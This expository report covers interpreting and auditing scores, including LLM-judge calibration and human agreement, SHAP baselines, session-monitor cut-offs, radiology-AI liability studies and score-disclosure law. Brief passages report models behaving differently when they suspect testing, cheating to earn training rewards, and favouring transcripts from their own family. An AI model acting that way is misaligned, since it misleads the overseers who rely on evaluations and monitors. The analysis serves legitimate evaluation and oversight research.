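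These figures are much easier to interpret than an average because a reader knows what a 6 stands for and how often it occurred. But cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that even this result is unclear, partly because of confusing wording and incomplete disclosure. The more important criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaved better when it suspected a test, the audit's other scores are too favourable, and the 43% doesn't show whether this happened or by how much.

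### Criteria and scored examples in the prompt

To give a judge's scores a definite meaning, a developer can describe the levels in the rubric, as Anthropic did for evaluation awareness, or add a scored example.

Lail and Markham tested both a short criterion and a scored example on 1,753 questions, each with four answers, one of them correct. The judge scored all four answers and was counted as right only if the correct one had the highest score without a tie. For safety questions, the added criterion was a sentence about whether the answer refuses harmful requests and avoids dangerous content. The table shows the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge.

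| Prompt | One call | Average of eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| With a one-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 83.6% |
| With a scored example of a bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |

Averaging eight calls helped most, partly because ties fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. The scored example added one or two points to a single call, depending on the example, but almost nothing with averaging. An example from an unrelated subject worked as well as a good answer from the same subject.

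The test measured only the order of the answers, so scored examples may still be useful for setting a scale. A judge that added two points to every score would have had the same accuracy. The example's score also came from a single call to the model itself, so it tied the judge to one of its own earlier scores, not to a human standard.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model judges directly with people. In one part of the study, judges rated answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The researchers tried several ways to improve three freely downloadable models.

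| Judge | Spread of its scores, as a multiple of people's | Correlation with people's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| With examples in the prompt | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Trained on human ratings | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| Trained, with human-rated examples in the prompt | 0.63 | 0.18 |

Putting examples in the prompt raised the correlation with people's scores almost as much as training did, and it takes far less work. Combining the two did best, but the researchers tried this on only one model. A correlation of 0.18 also accounts for only about 3% of the variation in people's scores. Training changed the spread of the scores far more than the correlation. The original judges bunched their scores together, while the trained ones spread them about as widely as people do but still mostly gave high scores to different answers than people did.

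### Rescaling a judge against human scores

A developer can convert a judge's scores after scoring instead of changing the prompt. This matters most when a company replaces its judge, since a 4 from the old judge may be equivalent to a 6 from the new one.

Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, propose keeping a fixed set of 32 conversations with human scores. Every new judge scores the same 32, and the developer then matches its average and spread to the human ones:

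converted score = human average + (human spread ÷ judge spread) × (judge's score − judge's average)

Rescaling each judge's scores to match the average and standard deviation of people's scores on a fixed set makes a new judge's scores comparable with human scores and those of earlier judges. Suppose people's scores on the set average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a new judge's average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. A 7 from the new judge is two standard deviations above its average, so it becomes 3 + 1.5 × 2 = 6. A 3 becomes 0, which is below the minimum on a scale that starts at 1, so the developer also has to decide how to handle scores that fall outside the scale.

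Züfle's group tested this on recorded conversations between strangers, who afterwards rated how well the conversation went. The table shows the distance between the distributions of the judges' and human scores on conversations outside the fixed set; smaller distances are better.

| Method | 8 random conversations | 32 random | 128 random | 32 selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
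| Matching average and spread | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Matching lowest and highest score | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Line of best fit to the human scores | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

With eight random conversations, most of the methods tested did no better than leaving the scores alone. Matching the average and spread helped a little with eight conversations and clearly with 32. Selecting the conversations carefully made up for having few of them. A developer with a handful of human labels may therefore do better to put them in the prompt as examples than to use them to adjust the scores, although this study didn't compare the two.

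The line of best fit does badly here because its converted scores spread too little. When a judge's scores are only weakly related to people's, the line is nearly flat and pulls every score towards the human average. But it predicts the human score for a single case better than matching the average and spread does. In the worked example, matching the average and spread turned the judge's 7 into a 6. If the correlation with people's scores is 0.3, close to the best in this study, the line of best fit turns the same 7 into 3.9, which is the average score people would give such a case. A company that opens every session scoring 5 or more would open this one under the first method and skip it under the second.

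Neither conversion improves the judge's ranking, since both keep the scores in the same order. Züfle and colleagues showed that judges' scores can share a scale and still rank agents poorly. They applied the conversion to 200 recorded phone conversations in which callers booked or changed a flight with a human or AI agent. The average distance between the judges' distributions of task-performance scores fell from 2.31 to 0.84. But when people had chosen the better of two agents, the judge models picked the same one only 38% to 65% of the time, depending on the model and the input. Individual people agreed with the other raters 84% of the time, and always picking the shorter conversation matched people's choices 65% of the time. The judges were fairly small models, and a stronger one might rank better, but the conversion would have made these scores look consistent whether or not the ranking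 was good.

The set that people score should include cases from the whole range of the safety scale. Random selection would work badly because harmful cases are rare. In the monitoring example, 1% of sessions were harmful, so a random set of 32 would have a 72% chance of containing none. The developer would then learn nothing about how the judge scores harmful sessions.

### How far judges and people disagree

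On safety questions, a judge's scores can be several times lower or higher than human scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compares the scores that people and two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, gave to 242 conversations between customers and voice agents for telecom and retail companies. The paper reports the ratio of the human average to each model's average. The model averages shown here are calculated from those ratios and are for the agents that had no information about the customer.

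| Measure | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of irreversible actions, telecom | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Safety recall, telecom | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Safety of irreversible actions, retail | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Safety recall, retail | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

In telecom, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 give nearly the same scores, but people's scores are more than five times as high. Someone who checked GPT-4.1 only against GPT-5 would have concluded that both were reliable. Singh and colleagues interpret the gap to mean that people recorded many more safety events than the models did.

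Rescaling the scores would not easily fix this. Multiplying GPT-4.1's scores for irreversible actions by about 5.5 would fit the telecom conversations, but it would raise the retail average from 0.47 to 2.6, far above the human average of 0.67. A developer would need separate human labels for each kind of conversation.

The human scores are imperfect too. In another telecom test, one annotator's average for safety recall was 1.04, although recall, as usually defined, can't exceed 1. But the three annotators' averages on the two safety measures typically differed by only 15% to 20%, so disagreement among people can't explain a fivefold gap. These comparisons of averages don't show whether the models and the people judged the same conversations unsafe.

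Mukherjee and colleagues measured agreement on individual answers. Three people and five judge models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| What they rated | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
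| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

The judges agreed with one another about as well as people did on language and hallucinations, but their agreement with people was only 58% as strong as people's agreement with each other on language and 66% as strong on hallucinations. On task quality, which depends on requirements that a rater can check, it was 88% as strong. The gap between the judges' agreement with each other and their agreement with people was larger still for the health questions when raters had to choose the better of two answers. Kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people.

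Judges can agree for reasons unrelated to being right. If two models both prefer longer answers, they will tend to give the same answers high scores, even if people don't care about length. Such shared preferences are likely because language models learn from much of the same text and go through similar training. Averaging several judges' scores removes the errors particular to each judge but not the errors they share. In this study, combining judges brought the result closer to the judges' shared view than to people's opinions.

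The way researchers compare judges with people can hide the problem. On task quality, a judge's correlation with a single person averaged 0.418, below the 0.474 between two people. Its correlation with the average of all three people's scores was 0.519, which exceeds 0.474 mainly because an average of three people's scores is less noisy than one person's. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that judges outperform humans. A fair test compares a judge and a person with the same target.

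These results come from Indian languages, in which models may judge less well than in English, and only the hallucination ratings are close to a safety question. The size of the gap may be quite different in Anthropic's audit, which is mostly in English. The warning about agreement between judges still applies to the audit, because its investigators and judge came from the same family as the model under test.

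### Ranking models and getting the level right

A judge can show poor agreement on single transcripts and still rank models correctly. Random errors with a standard deviation of two points change an average over 4,100 transcripts by only about 0.03, so an audit with a noisy judge can still detect small differences between models. A constant error doesn't change the ranking either, but it makes every score wrong. If a judge were one point too lenient with every model, a company that had decided not to release any model scoring above 2 would release some that it should hold back.

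The ranking of models can be wrong when the judge's errors differ between them. Anthropic tested whether its models grade transcripts more generously when told that Claude wrote them. Mythos 5.1 did so slightly, the first model since Opus 4.7 to show this bias. The bias has little effect on comparisons between Claude models if the judge is equally lenient to each, but it could give Claude an unfair lead over another company's model. Mythos 5 was the judge in the September audit, so this finding doesn't cast doubt on those scores, but it would be a reason for caution if Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 the next judge.

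Some of the company's other tests use a judge that answers yes or no, which produces a rate instead of an average score. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that Mythos 5.1 had cheated and earned a reward for it in about 0.06% of episodes during training on a large group of coding tasks. For the earlier models tested, the figure ranged from 0.12% to 0.44%. A reader can understand 6 episodes in 10,000 without knowing how a ten-point scale works. But at such low rates, the judge's mistakes could easily make up most of the total. If it wrongly flagged one honest episode in 2,000, about five of those six would be false alarms. The lowest rate is the most exposed to this error, and the simplest way to measure the error would be for people to read the flagged episodes.

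## Explaining and auditing scored decisions

People who check or contest a score usually want to know what raised it, so many systems list contributions beside the total, such as "location added 8 points". If nobody has calibrated or anchored the score, reviewers can't tell what those 8 points mean any more than they can tell what a total of 62 means, but the list still shows which facts affected the score most.

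On a log-odds scale, a given contribution always multiplies the odds by the same factor. Adding 0.69 doubles the odds, as does adding 8 points on the monitor's Platt curve. The reader still needs the starting probability, because doubling the odds can change the probability a little or a lot.

| Score without the 8 points | Score with them | Risk without them | Risk with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
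| 54 | 62 | 4.0% | 7.6% |
| 90 | 98 | 46% | 63% |

For the session that scored 62, the screen could show "location raised the estimated risk from 4.0% to 7.6%". An analyst with a 5% threshold would see that the session is above it only because of the location.

### Contributions depend on a baseline

To calculate how much location added to a session's score, a program has to compare the session with one that leaves location out. Most models can't accept a blank, so the program replaces the location with a value from another case or group of cases, called the baseline or background data. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates each fact's contribution with Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In principle, the program adds the facts one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each fact changes the score. The contributions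 add up to the difference between the case's score and the baseline score.

Suppose the monitor uses only two facts, whether the agent connected from an unfamiliar location and whether it opened a password file. A session scores 10 with neither, 14 with only the unfamiliar location, 50 with only the password file, and 62 with both. The location adds 4 points if it is counted first and 12 if it is counted second, so its contribution is the average, 8. The password file adds 40 points if counted first and 48 if counted second, so its contribution is 44. Together they account for the 52 points between 10 and 62.

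| Baseline session | Baseline score | Location adds | Password file adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 10 | 8 | 44 |
| Password file only | 50 | 12 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar location only | 14 | 0 | 48 |

The session and its score are the same in all three rows. All three explanations are correct, but an analyst who saw only "password file: 0" might conclude that the monitor ignores password files.

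In practice, the program usually averages over many baseline cases. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how much the choice of baseline matters, using a deliberately sexist hiring model that recommends every man and no women. For a man who is good at lifting, the model's output is 1. If the baseline is the applicant pool, which is 90% male, the average output is 0.9 and being male contributes only 0.1. If the baseline gives men and women equal weight, the average is 0.5 and being male contributes 0.5. A third version fills in missing facts using their correlations with the known ones. It splits the 0.1 equally between being male and being good at lifting, because every good lifter in the pool is a man. Someone checking the model for discrimination could take this as evidence that it uses lifting ability, which it does not.

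Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of every contribution. In *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), four inputs contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4 to an output of 10 when the baseline is all zeros. With 100 random baseline points, the average output is 20.36 and all four contributions are negative.

Developers often justify Shapley values by citing a proof that no other method satisfies certain reasonable conditions. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that this uniqueness proof is meaningless because people apply the formula to models in several ways, with very different results. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that even one version can give different explanations of the same case when a program draws a new sample of background data. An auditor therefore needs the background data as well as the model to reproduce an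 explanation.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing a baseline that fits the comparison in the reader's question. An analyst who asks why the monitor flagged a session needs a baseline of unflagged sessions, while one who asks why it scored higher than other flagged sessions needs those sessions as the baseline. *Do not explain without context* (2021) gives a similar example from lending, in which one person's wages raise their credit score and their savings lower it when the baseline is all applicants. A baseline of people who repaid their loans gives different contributions, and is more useful if the person wants to know how to get a loan.

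Explanations may make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who carried out 3,735 case reviews. They saw a model's score and percentile, with or without a chart of these values. None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest gain. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60%. Participants were least likely to call the version with a baseline of zeros clear. All participants saw a percentile, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations of a score shown alone would do worse.

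### Scores that nothing can contradict

Nobody can show that a score is right or wrong if it doesn't specify an outcome, population or period, as with the composite trust scores described earlier. If a highly rated AI agent leaks a customer's data, the vendor can reply that the score covered a different kind of failure, or that it applied to typical customers over a longer period. A year without leaks wouldn't show that the score was right either.

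A definite statement about the monitor would be: "In this product, investigators find harm within 30 days in 12.5% of sessions that score 60–79." One harmless session doesn't contradict this statement, but the results of many sessions can. If it is correct, investigators should find harm in about 30 of the next 240 such sessions, and the count should usually fall between 20 and 40, allowing for chance. If they find harm in 60, the stated frequency is too low.

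This test needs a definition of harm, a period and a population. If nobody has defined "harm", one auditor may count only completed data leaks and another may include attempts that a filter blocked. Without a period, the vendor can always say that the harm hasn't happened yet. Without a population, a customer who finds that 1.4% of sessions in the band were harmful can't tell whether the score is wrong or came from a product with a higher base rate.

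An auditor needs several other records to carry out the test and interpret the result.

| Record | Example for the monitor | What it allows an auditor to do |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, population and period | Harm that investigators confirm within 30 days, in one named product | Decide which cases count as harmful |
| Direction | Higher is more suspicious | Avoid confusing risk with trust, which runs the other way |
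| Range | 0 to 100 | Tell whether 62 is near the top |
| Distribution | 3% of sessions score 60 or more | Notice when scores shift |
| Calibration table | 30 harmful among 240 sessions scoring 60–79 | Compare stated and observed frequencies |
| Cut-offs | 60, with the dates when it applied | Work out which cases the company flagged |
| Version | Model, settings and background data | Reproduce the score and its explanation |
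| Overrides | Score shown, reviewer's decision and reason | See when people disagreed and whether they were right |

The calibration table should contain counts as well as percentages, since 12.5% could mean 30 of 240 sessions or one of eight. The version record should also include the score the reviewer saw. In Allegheny County, researchers could study the faulty child-protection scores only because they could compare the displayed scores with recalculated ones.

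An override rate is hard to interpret alone. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with risk tools such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because the tools miss some circumstances. A rate far below 10% could mean that staff are deferring to the tool or that the tool is unusually good, and an auditor has to compare outcomes to tell which. Suppose analysts dismiss 60 of the monitor's 300 flagged sessions after a quick look, and investigators later examine all 300. If they find harm in 3 of the 60 dismissed sessions and 57 of the other 240, the rates are 5% and 24%, so the analysts were good at spotting false alarms. If they find harm in 12 of the dismissed sessions and 48 of the others, both rates are 20%, so the analysts did no better than random selection.

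### Errors below the cut-off

This comparison works only because investigators also examined the dismissed sessions. Most organisations examine only the cases they act on, so they never learn the outcomes of the rest. If the company investigates only sessions that score 60 or more, it will find 60 harmful ones and miss the other 40. Because its records won't include the missed cases, someone could easily conclude that the monitor catches every harmful session.

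The simplest remedy is to investigate a random sample of unflagged sessions. A sample of 500 from the 9,700 unflagged sessions in the example would contain about two harmful ones on average. Finding two would give only a rough estimate, since that result is compatible with anything from about 5 to 140 harmful sessions among all 9,700. The monitor might be catching 92% of harmful sessions or only 30%.

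There is also about a 12% chance that the sample would contain no harmful sessions. If none of n random cases has an outcome, the 95% upper limit on that outcome's rate is about 3/n. For 500 sessions that is 0.6%, or about 58 harmful sessions among the 9,700. A monitor that misses almost half of all harmful sessions could therefore still show no errors in 500 checks.

The company could find more harmful sessions by concentrating its sample on scores just below the cut-off. If it randomly picked 250 sessions from the 40–59 band and 125 from each of the two lower bands, it would expect to find about eight harmful sessions and would learn much more about whether to lower the cut-off to 40. But to estimate the total, it would have to weight each band by its size, so one harmful session in the sample from the lowest band would count as 56. The estimated total would be only slightly more precise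 than with a simple random sample, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 7,000 sessions with the lowest scores.

*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* reports that a British audit of software for detecting brain bleeds found 69 false alarms and 16 missed bleeds, which were 14.3% of all the bleeds. The auditing radiologists found the missed bleeds only because they also checked scans the software hadn't flagged. Nine of the 16 were bleeds around the brain's surface, mostly tiny ones, and the radiologists didn't report any of the 16 as significant.

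Outcomes can also be missing because the people who supply them make mistakes. In the mammogram simulation by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists had also missed 82 of the cancers in the examinations that nobody would read at the higher cut-off. An audit that took the radiologists' original decisions as correct would have left them out. If a practice stopped reading those examinations, even the cancers radiologists had caught would be missing from its screening records until the women received a diagnosis some other way.

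Acting on a score can also hide that the score was correct. If the company stops a suspicious session before any data leaks, an auditor who counts only completed leaks will record a false alarm. The outcome definition therefore has to include prevented harm, which usually requires a judgement about what would have happened without the intervention.

### Jurors who learned the AI's error rates

The same records may matter if a reviewer ends up in court. In 2025, Bernstein's group published an experiment in *NEJM AI* in which 1,334 American adults acted as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions, an AI system had also examined the scan and either found the problem or missed it too.

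AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, reports the main results.

| What jurors read | Held the radiologist liable: brain bleed | Held the radiologist liable: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When jurors also learned that the AI had a false discovery rate of 50%, meaning half of its flags were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that disclosing error rates reduced the tendency to judge radiologists more harshly when the AI disagreed with them. Bernstein warns in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something an AI has correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without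 AI.

Jurors who weren't told the error rate may have assumed that the AI was almost always right. A false discovery rate of 50% corrects that assumption, but it doesn't show that the radiologist was right to dismiss the flag. At that rate, a flagged scan has a 50% chance of showing a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. Flagging scans by coin toss would produce a much higher false discovery rate, because most scans don't show a bleed, but some jurors may have taken "wrong half the time" to mean that the software was no better than a coin toss.

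Radiologists might feel freer to disagree with an AI if they knew that a jury would see its error rates, although the experiment measured only jurors' reactions. A radiologist who expects blame for overruling a flag has a reason to order an unnecessary test instead. The effect would probably depend on the error rate. A juror who learned that only 2% of flags were false might judge a radiologist more severely than a juror who had no figure would. That could be a good thing, since reviewers should find it easier to overrule an unreliable system than a reliable one. Real jurors would also hear experts from both sides, who could argue about which error rate applied to the patient.

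A second experiment suggests that the order of work also affects whether jurors find fault. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found fault with a radiologist who missed a bleed after reading the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read the scan twice. Asking radiologists to record a judgement before they see the AI's output may therefore protect them in court and give the hospital useful override records. But AJMC (2026) notes that the experiment can't predict the outcome of real cases, and nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI has missed the abnormality.

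### What the law requires

Several laws and court rulings require organisations to disclose or explain scores, but few of them require a specific reference point. None of those compared here requires anyone to state how often past cases with the same score had the predicted outcome.

| Rule | Who receives the information | Reference point required |
|---|---|---|
| US credit-score notices | Loan applicants | Range of possible scores and, in some notices, a comparison with other consumers |
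| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations that use a high-risk system | None specified, but they must be able to interpret its output |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People who oversee a high-risk system | None specified, but they must be able to interpret its output |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain decisions | None |
| EU court ruling in C-203/22 | People affected by automated decisions | None specified |
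| *State v. Loomis* | Sentencing judges in Wisconsin | None, only warnings |

The American credit rules are the most specific. A lender that offers some customers worse terms because of their credit reports normally has to tell them so, but it can instead send applicants a notice about their credit scores. For loans not secured by a home, *§ 1022.74 Exceptions*, a rule of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires the notice to give the applicant's score, the range of possible scores, the date and the source. The notice must also show how the score compares with other consumers' scores, either in words or in a graph such as a bar chart with at least six bars. The official model notice, *Understanding Your Credit Score* (2011), adds that higher scores generally lead to better offers.

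That covers the direction, range and distribution in the auditor's table. The notice doesn't have to state how many people with the same score fail to repay, although lenders usually know this. Lenders send a different notice to applicants they refuse. In 2011, the Federal Reserve changed its model refusal notices to include the credit score and related information when the lender used a score. Refusal notices that include a score must give its range and the main factors that lowered it, but don't have to compare it with other consumers' scores. An applicant who gets the loan may therefore learn more about what the score means than one who is refused.

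The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on providers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that cover accuracy and, where applicable, the information users need to interpret the output. Article 14 requires them to design a system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly, guard against automation bias and override it. A provider of a unitless score could hardly meet these duties without giving some reference point for the score, but it can choose that reference point. A percentile might satisfy a regulator even if the provider had never checked the score against outcomes.

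These two articles don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

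Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, including the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to most Annex III systems, when a decision that relies on one has legal or similarly significant effects. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 applies, as set out in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. It is less clear how much force the article has before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

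European data-protection law already gives people a similar right when a decision is automated. In the leading case, the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The firm that had assessed her later sent her a score that suggested very good credit, and told her only that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting".

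The court ruled that the firm had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually used. A complex formula alone would not be enough. An Austrian court could accept an explanation of how much different personal data would have changed the result. For example, she might learn that the phone company would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for two more years. This would show her how far she was from the cut-off, which may be more useful to her than a list of points, although the score would still have no unit.

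An expert in the case wanted the firm to hand over other people's scores from the six months before and after the claimant's, so she could check whether it had treated her consistently. The ruling doesn't guarantee her that comparison. If a firm objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. An Austrian rule that generally put trade secrets first was therefore incompatible with EU law.

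The right may not help when a human reviewer makes the real decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. A score that a reviewer treats as one fact among many probably falls outside that rule. Article 86 also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output. The data-protection rules could change too, because a separate package of amendments to them was still awaiting final approval in July 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues.

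In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if the report comes with written warnings. These must explain that the developer keeps the weights secret, that the scores identify groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about racial bias. They must also say that the tool was designed to help corrections staff, not for sentencing, and that it compares defendants with a national sample but has not yet been validated for Wisconsin. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence.

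The warning about the national sample identifies the comparison group but doesn't explain what a score means in it. At an earlier hearing, a defence expert had complained that the judge didn't know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis had argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose formula was secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his report. Checking them would have let him correct a wrong number of arrests, but not a wrong weight or an exaggerated risk.

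The court intended the warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give the score, but the warning that Vaccaro and Waldo tested had no clear benefit. Wisconsin justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to also explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. She wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem", and that when the justices asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked, "few answers were available".
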